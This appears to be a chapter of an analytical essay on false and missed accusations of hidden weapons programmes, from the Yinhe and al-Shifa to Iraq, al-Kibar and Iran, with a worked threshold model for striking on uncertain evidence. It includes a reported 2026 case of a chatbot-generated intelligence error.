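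Officials disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that some still believed the chemicals had been aboard when the ship left China and that someone had secretly unloaded or dumped them. The Stanford University News Service reported another explanation from Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme. His sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had forbidden their export. This account is second-hand, but it would explain how good sources could produce a false accusation, because they could have known of the plan without hearing that China had cancelled it. Tkacik never found out whether China had fooled the analysts or a container had failed to reach the ship.

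The mistake killed nobody, but it held up a ship and gave China a standard reply to later American accusations. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, told the Los Angeles Times he feared it would make everyone "super-cautious", which would lead to more missed programmes. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said he didn't care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because what mattered was that people saw the United States would act. His position went further than Cheney's eight years later, which still required a one percent chance that the threat was real.

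A second Chinese ship came under suspicion in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report saying the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme had circulated across the US military. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to Schuler's (2026) summary of the CNN story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for an intelligence report, which gave readers little reason to suspect that the central claim came from a chatbot.

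Just before the planned operation, officials checked how the analyst had reached the report's conclusion. They found the error without having to search the ship, and called the operation off.

Headlines about the case focused on how close it came to war. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's wording at length. According to CNN, four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one said that the report "almost started a war". CNN wrote more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese ship could have risked a conflict. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), published in China's *Global Times*, attributed the remark to CNN's "sources"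 in the plural.

The evidence for the preparations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that war was close. Boarding a ship is a serious act, but it doesn't usually start a war. In November 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, American commandos boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related cargo on its way from China to Iran, and no fighting with China followed. A boarding during a war with Iran might have gone worse, particularly if the crew had resisted.

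All of CNN's sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that nobody has identified the chatbot, and that CNN's sources knew of similar AI errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

### The al-Shifa factory

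On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on bin Laden's camps in Afghanistan and on al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The main evidence against the factory was a soil sample from nearby. The CIA reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical Sudan could have used to make the nerve gas VX.

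Officials differed widely in how confident they were about the plant. Two days before the embassy bombings, the White House counterterrorism staff wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan", according to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*. Mary McCarthy, the White House official responsible for intelligence programmes, warned at first that the government needed "much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options. After the strike, an American official quoted by The Independent claimed "high confidence" that the factory produced an ingredient of VX, and said that officials had seen no commercial products sold from it. In fact, it was the largest pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum and made medicines for people and animals.

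Sandy Berger, then national security adviser, told the 9/11 Commission that he had thought about what might happen if the government spared the factory and nerve gas turned up in the New York subway two weeks later. This is the same reasoning from high stakes that Cheney's remark later made famous. It was not absurd, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released sarin in the Tokyo subway three years earlier and bin Laden had just killed more than two hundred people.

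Whether it justified the strike depends on harms that Berger's question left out. Suppose that a nerve gas attack would have killed 3,000 people, that a real weapons plant had a one in ten chance of leading to such an attack, and that bombing the plant would have halved that chance. The strike would have saved 150 lives on average if the suspicion was right. If bombing an innocent factory killed ten people and did no other harm, the strike would have been justified if the suspicion had more than about a 6 percent chance of being right. But a factory that makes medicines is useful even if it also makes weapons. If the loss of those medicines killed 200 people, the strike would have been a mistake even if the suspicion was certainly true.

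The strike killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to the encyclopedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*. Nobody has established how many people later died for lack of medicine. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time, guessed several tens of thousands but had no count to support that figure.

The evidence against the factory looked weaker after its owner, Salah Idris, commissioned European laboratories to test samples from the ruins. As Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility*, they found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance it breaks down into. EMPTA disappears quickly, and when the chemists added some to Sudanese soil, less than 2 percent was left after five days. But EMPA can probably last for years, so its absence is evidence against the factory having made EMPTA. A laboratory reportedly analysed the CIA's soil sample a month after an agent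 collected it. Because EMPTA breaks down so quickly, a positive result would be surprising unless the soil had contained a great deal of it or someone had preserved the sample well.

In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Daniel Benjamin, a former member of Clinton's National Security Council staff, pointed out that Idris was suing the United States and that firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had washed the site before the tests. Both points are fair, but his critic, Eric Reeves, thought the more important question was how much evidence an attack on a foreign capital should require, and wanted evidence compelling enough to share with the world. Benjamin replied that Clinton could not wait for courtroom evidence that might never be obtainable.

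In an earlier article in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin and Steven Simon had acknowledged that the suspected chemical weapons work may have taken place elsewhere in Khartoum. An al-Qaeda defector's testimony pointed to another compound a few miles from the suspected building.

In April 2000, Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. McCarthy, who had once urged caution, helped draft the reply with Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief. Their memo, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000), defended the strike on the basis of "incomplete, but persuasive" information. It also showed that analysts had relied partly on the soil sample to infer that the factory belonged to Sudan's military-industrial corporation. Anyone who counted the sample and the military connection as independent evidence would therefore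 have overestimated the probability that the charge was true. Clarke and McCarthy also acknowledged that the government had not known at the time of the strike that Idris owned the factory.

Clinton and his senior advisers still told the 9/11 Commission that they had been right, but the commission knew of no independent evidence supporting the CIA's assessment. It also thought that the doubts about al-Shifa, along with the failure to kill bin Laden and the partisan fights of the time, probably influenced later decisions about using force against him. Berger said he had felt no such constraint. If the commission is right, a probably false accusation made the United States less likely to act against a real threat, al-Qaeda, in the three years before September 11.

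### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

American suspicions about North Korea in 1998 concerned a huge underground site near the village of Kumchang-ri. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen the plutonium programme at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. The underground site was only 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the same military construction crew had built both. Some analysts judged from the amount of excavated soil that the site could hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. They also thought nearby dams and a pipeline might be part of a cooling system.

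These were reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they also fit other explanations. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, pointed out that the country put all sorts of things underground. He accused intelligence officials of leaking the story to influence policy, and said the United States should demand an inspection before reaching conclusions.

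The Clinton administration negotiated access to the suspected site in North Korea. North Korea first demanded $300 million, but later agreed to a visit while the United States supplied food aid and a potato-growing project. NTI puts the food at 600,000 tons, worth about as much as the original demand, although the Arms Control Association notes that Washington insisted the aid was strictly humanitarian. In May 1999, about nine months after newspapers first reported the suspicion, a team of fourteen Americans visited the site and found what the State Department called "an extensive, empty tunnel complex".

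Finding the tunnel empty did not show what North Korea had meant to put in it. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) quotes the State Department as saying that construction had not reached the stage where relevant equipment would be expected. But the team's measurements helped the government conclude that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor, especially the type at Yongbyon, FAS reports. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) says that a second team returned in May 2000 and found the site unchanged.

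The inspection carried far less risk than bombing the mountain, which might have started a war on the Korean peninsula, but it covered only Kumchang-ri. At about this time, North Korea was developing another route to a bomb by enriching uranium with Pakistani help, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon. The people who thought that North Korea was cheating were right, although they had the wrong site and probably the wrong technology. A clean inspection should greatly lower the estimated probability of covert work at the inspected site, but lower it much less for the whole country.

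### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Missed programmes are the best argument for acting on weak evidence, and Cheney had direct experience of one as secretary of defence during the 1991 Gulf War. In August 2002, he told a veterans' convention that before that war the top analysts had thought Saddam Hussein was at least five years from a nuclear weapon, and perhaps ten. After the war, he said, the government learned that Saddam had been much closer, perhaps within a year.

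Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors and American planners missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s. They checked the material that Iraq declared and found nothing missing, while Iraqi scientists worked in secret in other buildings on the same site. When the bombing began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear facilities. After the war, UN inspectors found more than twenty.

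Iraq's largest secret effort used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with powerful magnets. The United States had used them to make the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, so few Western analysts thought to look for them. An Iraqi defector revealed them after the Gulf War. In June 1991, inspectors chased trucks carrying the equipment away and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had also started a crash effort in 1990 to make one bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

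It is harder to say how close Iraq came to a weapon. The IAEA later found no sign that Iraq's own enrichment had produced more than a few grams of weapon-grade uranium, so "within a year" is plausible only if the crash effort had gone well. Missing the programme did little harm largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait before he had a weapon. If he had waited a few years, the coalition might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq, or might never have formed.

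A lower standard of evidence for using force would not have solved the problem. American analysts already believed that Saddam wanted a bomb, but they were wrong about the methods, the number of sites and the speed. In 1991 the coalition was legally and politically free to bomb nuclear targets and did so for weeks, yet much of the programme survived because the coalition didn't know where it was. The programme was discovered because a defector talked and the defeated Iraqi government had to let inspectors in.

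Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating, may have strengthened Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a weapon, and that the strike prompted Saddam to start a determined, secret effort with far more money and staff.

The memory of 1991 then contributed to the opposite mistake. Analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again, and they tended to interpret gaps in the evidence as signs of Iraqi deception. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which they had produced in under three weeks. It stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear programme, and with moderate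 confidence that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009.

The nuclear case relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the Energy Department, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence as a whole made a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons came mainly from one defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted to lying.

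UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections in less than four months. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of dozens of them, but they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said he needed months, rather than weeks or years, to complete the main remaining tasks. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

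The Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian specialists, then searched the country. Its final report, which Charles Duelfer presented in 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and had been ambiguous about them partly to deter Iran. In 2005 a presidential commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that politicians had forced analysts to change their conclusions, but acknowledged that the atmosphere had not encouraged scepticism. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

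Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of individual deaths, has recorded roughly 187,000 to 211,000 civilian deaths from violence since the invasion. Brown University's Costs of War project, which also counts combatants, put direct deaths from the violence in Iraq at about 280,000 to 315,000 up to March 2023. That figure excludes indirect deaths, such as those caused by damage to hospitals. A household survey published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013 estimated about 405,000 excess deaths from all war-related causes by 2011, with a very wide margin of error. Nearly 4,500 American troops had died by the end of 2011.

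The Costs of War project estimated American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, and at $2.9 trillion including veterans' care until 2050. These totals include the later war against Islamic State, and some of the deaths in Iraq might have happened anyway under Saddam or in a civil war after him. But even a small fraction of the spending and deaths would make the accusation against Iraq by far the most harmful of the known false accusations.

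The decision to invade Iraq fits the one percent doctrine only in part, because the agencies told Bush with high confidence that Iraq had banned weapons. A leader who demanded strong evidence could have read their estimate and gone to war, so a demanding standard helps only if someone also checks the sources behind the confidence. The low-probability reasoning applied to the danger that Saddam would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda, which is the kind of danger Tenet understood Cheney's rule to be for. In the same estimate, the agencies had only low confidence in their judgement about whether a desperate Saddam would do this.

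The inspections also offered a way to resolve the uncertainty. Saddam would have had little chance to build a weapon during the months Blix said he needed, with inspectors in the country and an army at the border. American officials replied that inspectors could not prove the absence of weapons, that Saddam had fooled inspectors before, and that the army could not wait in the desert indefinitely. Keeping the army waiting was a real difficulty, but a few more months would have been a small burden compared with the war.

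### The Soviet biological programme

The largest known biological weapons programme to be missed was in the Soviet Union, a country that nobody could have attacked. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Soon afterwards, it expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

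In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons plant and said so publicly the next year. Some distinguished scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that interviewed victims' families and mapped where people had been on the day of the leak. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which ruled out tainted meat as the cause.

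From 1984, the American government officially accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme, but did not know how big it was. That changed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, the year in which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

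The failure was much more about misjudging the programme's scale than about missing its existence. An earlier accusation had also made the true one harder to believe. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the samples looked like bee droppings, and most outside experts came to doubt the charge.

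A willingness to act on low probabilities might have justified more spying, more pressure for inspections and better defences against disease, all of which carried little risk if the suspicion was wrong. It would not have justified force, because an attack on the Soviet Union would have risked nuclear war however strong the evidence. When Pasechnik's information arrived, the British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and obtained visits to several sites in January 1991. The Soviet hosts blocked access to parts of the buildings and lied about what the equipment was for. Foreign governments did not stop the programme, though it did no known harm to anyone outside the Soviet Union.

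### Al-Kibar

Syria's al-Kibar reactor is the best example in favour of a preventive strike. Syria began building it in the desert near the Euphrates around 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite pictures but did not understand its purpose until the spring of 2007, when Israel gave Washington photographs from inside. The photographs showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon, and it was nearly ready to operate.

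The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the suspected Syrian reactor. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush recalls that his intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because they could not find the facilities needed to turn the reactor's plutonium into a weapon. He told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies would call it a weapons programme. He overruled Cheney, preferring to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, under threat of force.

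By then the administration that critics identified with the one percent doctrine was asking for something much closer to proof, and Bush may have asked for too much. In intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or fragmentary, not that the conclusion is unlikely. American officials said in 2008 that the reactor was not set up to generate electricity and was poorly suited to research. A secret, North Korean-style reactor with no civilian use was probably for making bombs, even if nobody could find the rest of the programme.

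Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of September 5–6, 2007. Syria did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to respond. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the rubble and put up a new structure on the site. IAEA inspectors found processed uranium particles there in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Islamic State captured the surrounding region in 2014, and Israeli officials have since argued that the group might have captured a reactor if Israel had not destroyed it.

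The American agencies' failure to recognise the reactor for about six years was clearly a miss. Bush's refusal to bomb it is harder to classify. It would have been a miss if Syria had rejected his demands and started the reactor, but Israel bombed the reactor before anyone could find out whether Syria would do so.

Nearly every term in the threshold calculation favoured a strike. The probability was high, and destroying the target would set Syria back by years. The target was a single building in a remote area, so few bystanders were at risk. Waiting was also dangerous, unlike in Iraq, because bombing a reactor after it starts can spread radioactive material. The main argument against a strike was the risk of war with Syria. No war followed, either because Israel judged that risk correctly or because it was lucky. The case does not support acting on a one percent suspicion, since Israel had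 photographs of the reactor.

### What a few famous cases can show

These cases do not show how often intelligence agencies are wrong, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many suspicions they raised over those decades. Four or five false alarms would be a much worse record out of ten suspicions than out of a thousand. Suspicions that analysts dropped seldom become public, and any list of missed programmes omits those that nobody ever discovered.

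Successes also attract less attention. In October 2003, American and British intelligence traced a shipment of centrifuge parts to the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship heading for Libya. The owner agreed to divert it to an Italian port, where inspectors found the parts. The tip helped to end Libya's nuclear programme. It was much like the one about the *Yinhe*, so anyone who judged such tips by that case alone would trust them too little.

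A small set of cases can still disprove a general claim. Analysts were wrong about Iraq despite their "high confidence", and "low confidence" did not mean that the Syrian reactor was harmless. Iraq was not innocent in 1990, even though it had a clean record with inspectors. The cases also give a leader questions to ask before acting, including whether two pieces of evidence come from the same source, as they partly did at al-Shifa, and whether a claim in a finished report began with a chatbot.

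The missed programmes support Cheney's rule less than they first appear to, because none of the three began as a one percent suspicion that leaders dismissed. In Iraq before 1991 and in the Soviet Union, governments already believed that a programme probably existed but did not know its size or location. At al-Kibar, they were almost certain about the reactor by the time they had to decide whether to act.

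Aum Shinrikyo comes closer to such a case. In 1994, Japanese police found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound but hesitated to move against a registered religious group. In March 1995, two days before a planned police raid, the cult attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Acting earlier on weaker evidence might well have saved them, and would have required only a search of the compound.

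## Why a short breakout time lowers the probability at which leaders act

Leaders who suspect a hidden weapon often face the same problem as the police who investigated Aum Shinrikyo, because better evidence takes time to collect and the suspect may finish the weapon first. In nuclear policy, the usual measure of the time available is breakout time, which is how long a party would need, after deciding to cheat, to reach the capability others fear. For Iran, the subject of most of this debate, it means how long the country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

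### How analysts estimate breakout time

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 4 or 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Iran enriches uranium gas in centrifuges, which spin very fast to separate the lighter U-235 from the heavier U-238 a little at a time. A breakout estimate therefore depends on how many centrifuges a country has, how powerful they are, and how much enriched gas it already holds.

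The more enriched that gas already is, the less of it a bomb requires. According to Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb*, making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly one bomb's worth, takes about 5,000 kilograms of natural uranium gas, but only 200 kilograms of gas at 20 percent or 60 kilograms at 60 percent. Enrichment mostly means removing U-238, which outnumbers U-235 by about 140 to one in natural uranium but only four to one at 20 percent. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* estimates that enriching to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

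Analysts count this work in separative work units. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that turning 168 kilograms of 60 percent uranium into fuel for five weapons takes 480 units, or 96 per weapon. A plant that does 10 units a day would need about ten days to fuel one weapon, and a plant with twice as many machines would need five. Real estimates are less exact, since outsiders don't know how well the machines will run or how much gas the operators will waste. Samore compares making these estimates to predicting an athlete's time in a race he or she has never run. In early 2020, Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* put Iran's breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

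A country that has broken out does not yet have a bomb. It still has to turn its enriched uranium gas into metal, shape the metal, build the explosives that compress it and, for most military uses, fit the device on a missile. In 2023 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, told Congress that Iran would need several months to produce a weapon. An Israeli intelligence officer had said in 2020 that this stage could take as long as two years. Iran could shorten this stage by doing some of the work in advance. It could also skip the last step of enrichment, because uranium enriched to 60 percent can be used directly in a crude device, as Brewer (2026) notes in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*.

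Governments still watch the material most closely, and Brewer, a former US National Security Council official, explained why in *Iran on the Nuclear Brink* (2022). Inspectors monitor enrichment more heavily than any other part of building a bomb. The later work can take place in scattered workshops that give few signs of their purpose. Once a bomb's worth of uranium leaves an inspected plant, outsiders may never find it.

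Breakout estimates also assume that the country cheats at plants inspectors know about. The American government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), so the published figures left out part of the danger. Samore calls the secret route "sneak out", and Iran has tried it. Around 1999, its leaders approved a plan to make five weapons by 2004, using uranium from a hidden plant under a mountain near Qom, now known as Fordow. Leaks and espionage exposed the effort.

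Building a secret enrichment plant takes years, which gives spies a long time to notice it. But if they notice it only when it is nearly finished, inspectors still have to locate it and get inside. A stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent also makes secret enrichment easier, because a smaller plant can finish the work.

### The timing condition

The response window is the time others have to detect a breakout and still stop or offset it. Days that pass before the first suspicion use up part of this window. Confirmation time is the time needed to establish reliably whether a suspicion is true. A leader can check first and still act in time only if confirmation and response together take less time than remains in the window.

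Brewer described Iran in June 2022 in terms of three clocks, for production, detection and response. Some outside experts thought Iran could make a bomb's worth of material in about ten days, and inspectors visited its enrichment sites about once a week. If Iran had started just after one visit, inspectors might have found out at the next with three days left. The news would then have had to reach Washington, where analysts would examine it and senior officials would debate what to do. The bombers best suited to hitting buried plants were in Missouri, possibly more than 30 hours' flight away. *Stopping an Undetectable Iranian Bomb* (Albright, Dubowitz and Kittrie, 2013) called the point at which a country could finish before anyone noticed "critical capability".

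Even a year can be too short for a diplomatic response. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a *Washington Post* article written while the 2015 nuclear deal was under negotiation, describes the possible delays. American intelligence agencies might need months to confirm a violation. Inspectors might then spend months arguing with Iran about access, and the UN Security Council might spend a few more arguing about what to do. Any new sanctions would still need time to hurt Iran's economy.

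According to the article, the United States could use force without waiting for the UN. A short window leaves a leader less time to collect evidence. An air strike takes days to organise and sanctions take months, so a short window also rules out the slower, milder responses that would do less harm if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

A short breakout time also makes ordinary disruptions look alarming. In April 2024, after firing more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, probably because it feared an Israeli attack on them. Brewer points out that others could have taken the closure for an attempt to break out or to move material. A day without inspections hardly matters when breakout takes a year, but it is a sizeable part of the time available to detect a breakout that takes a week or two. The closure did not lead anyone to attack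 the enrichment plants.

### What the danger of delay does to the threshold

The basic threshold probability came from comparing acting with doing nothing. A leader who has some time can also check first and act only if the suspicion proves right. As before, let p be the chance that the hidden programme is real, L the loss if nobody stops it, and F the harm of a false accusation. Let d be the chance that checking first comes too late to stop a real programme. Suppose, for now, that checking is accurate and does no harm apart from the delay, and that acting always works and does no harm apart from F.

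Acting at once then causes a loss only if the target is innocent, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Checking first causes a loss only if the programme is real and the answer comes too late, so its expected loss is pdL. Acting at once is better when

(1 − p)F < pdL

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > F / (F + dL)

| Chance that checking comes too late (d) | L = 9F | L = 99F | L = 999F |
|---|---|---|---|
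| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

In the column where L is 99 times F, a leader who almost certainly has time to check needs about even odds before striking at once. If checking is sure to come too late, it is no better than doing nothing, and the threshold drops to one percent. The stakes and the harm to an innocent target are the same in both cases. A careful leader can therefore reach Cheney's one percent, but only if they believe that the loss would be about a hundred times as bad as striking an innocent target, that there is no time to check, and that the strike will work.

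The simplifying assumptions all affect the result, some much more than others. If checking does a tenth as much harm as a false accusation, perhaps by exposing a spy, the 50 percent threshold falls only to 45 percent. Missed programmes matter far more, because an inspection that misses a real programme protects nobody even when it is on time. If inspections miss a share m of real programmes, d + (1 − d)m replaces d. Missing one in ten lowers the 50 percent threshold to about 8 percent.

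Weaknesses in the attack itself raise the threshold. If the attack prevents only a share e of the loss, acting quickly gains only that share, and the threshold becomes F/(F + deL). With d at 10 percent and L at 99F, an attack that works half the time raises the threshold from 9 to 17 percent. If the attack always works but also causes a loss K, the threshold is (F + K)/(F + dL + (1 − d)K). The last term is included because a leader who checks first causes the loss K only if the programme is real and there is still time to attack. When K equals F, the threshold also rises from 9 to 17 percent.

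Governments can partly control d. In 2022 Brewer proposed daily inspections, instruments that measure enrichment continuously, rehearsals for senior officials, and refuelling aircraft kept ready for a strike. When L is 99F, cutting d from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the threshold from 9 to 50 percent, so a leader could demand much better evidence without running a greater risk. The suspected country also has a reason to accept more inspections, because they make a mistaken attack less likely. Moving bombers closer is riskier because it might provoke the dash it is meant to stop.

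The threshold also depends heavily on what counts as "too late." A check that finishes after the enrichment does may still be in time if the country needs months more to build a weapon and others can still stop it. People who measured Iran's window by the time needed for enrichment could therefore reach a very different threshold from people who measured it by the time needed to build a weapon.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the June 2025 strikes

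Before an interim agreement in 2013, estimates put Iran's breakout time at two or three months. The 2015 deal (JCPOA) aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least a decade. Samore writes that under the deal Iran gave up its uranium enriched to 20 percent, cut its stock of low-enriched uranium gas from about 7,000 kilograms to 300, and reduced its centrifuges from roughly 19,000 to 5,000. The American government considered a year long enough to organise a response, according to the Washington Institute (2015).

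President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran ended the additional monitoring that the deal required. That April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, after sabotage at its Natanz plant widely blamed on Israel. According to the Congressional Research Service, by March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week. In May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week". The time available to stop enrichment at known sites had shrunk from a year to days, and inspectors could see less than before.

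Inspectors had measured most of this capability, so it was not covert. Outsiders could not observe whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb, so the probability that mattered, p, was the probability that they had. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the programme he suspended in 2003. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reported that American intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to make a weapon and deliver it to a target. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, believed Iran could get a usable weapon sooner if it tried. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency had no proof of "a systemic effort" to move towards a weapon.

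Brewer reports that from about March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that could help them build a bomb. By July, American agencies had stopped stating that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring ways to make a crude device. American officials said that the scientists' earlier work was not a renewed weapons programme and did not show a decision to build a bomb.

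Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Fox News that Iran had "a secret plan to weaponize the uranium" and was "marching very quickly", but he estimated that a bomb was between a few months and a year away. When reporters asked Trump about Gabbard's testimony, he replied "I don't care what she said" (The Public's Radio, *Israel and U.S. intelligence differ on status of Iran's nuclear program*). He also said that Iran had been "weeks away" from a bomb. That was a reasonable figure for the uranium alone, but Sherman (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, found that experts' estimates for a weapon ready to launch ran from months to two years.

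On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place. American and Iranian negotiators had also been about to hold a sixth round of talks. On June 21 the United States joined the attack, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

### The case for and against the strikes

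Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) said that level of enrichment had "no plausible peaceful use". In the spring of 2024 Iranian officials began to threaten openly that they might build nuclear weapons if Israel attacked, and the weapons-related research made those threats more believable. Supporters of the strikes could reasonably put p well above one percent, despite Gabbard's testimony. They could also argue that attacking had become less dangerous. Israel had crippled Iran's ally Hezbollah in 2024 and destroyed Iran's best air defences, which Iran might have rebuilt if Israel had waited.

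Opponents could reply that there was still time to check, and their strongest support is Israel's own intelligence. Brewer thinks it was probably good enough to make Israel confident that it would learn of a dash for a bomb before Iran could finish. That confidence made both attacking and waiting less dangerous. If Israel could expect a warning, d was small, and attacking that week required much better evidence than attacking after a warning would have.

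Suppose L is 99 times F and a strike prevents a quarter of the expected loss. A leader who thinks the chance to stop Iran ends when it finishes enriching, within a week, might set d at 100 percent and get a threshold of about 4 percent. A leader who thinks others could still stop Iran during the months of weapon-building might set d at 10 percent and get a threshold of about 29 percent. Someone who put the chance of an Iranian decision to build a bomb at 15 percent would attack at once under the first view but keep investigating under the second. Both thresholds are illustrative, and both would be higher if they counted the harm a strike does even when the suspicion is right.

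The longer window seems closer to the truth. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued after the strikes that it hardly mattered where the enriched uranium was, because Iran could not make a weapon without the plant at Isfahan that turned the gas into metal. If he was right, the United States could have waited until Iran began enriching to weapons grade and still stopped it by bombing that plant. But this plan would fail if Iran had a second, hidden conversion plant, and some of the uranium was probably already in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The chance of acting too late was therefore well above zero, though far short of certainty.

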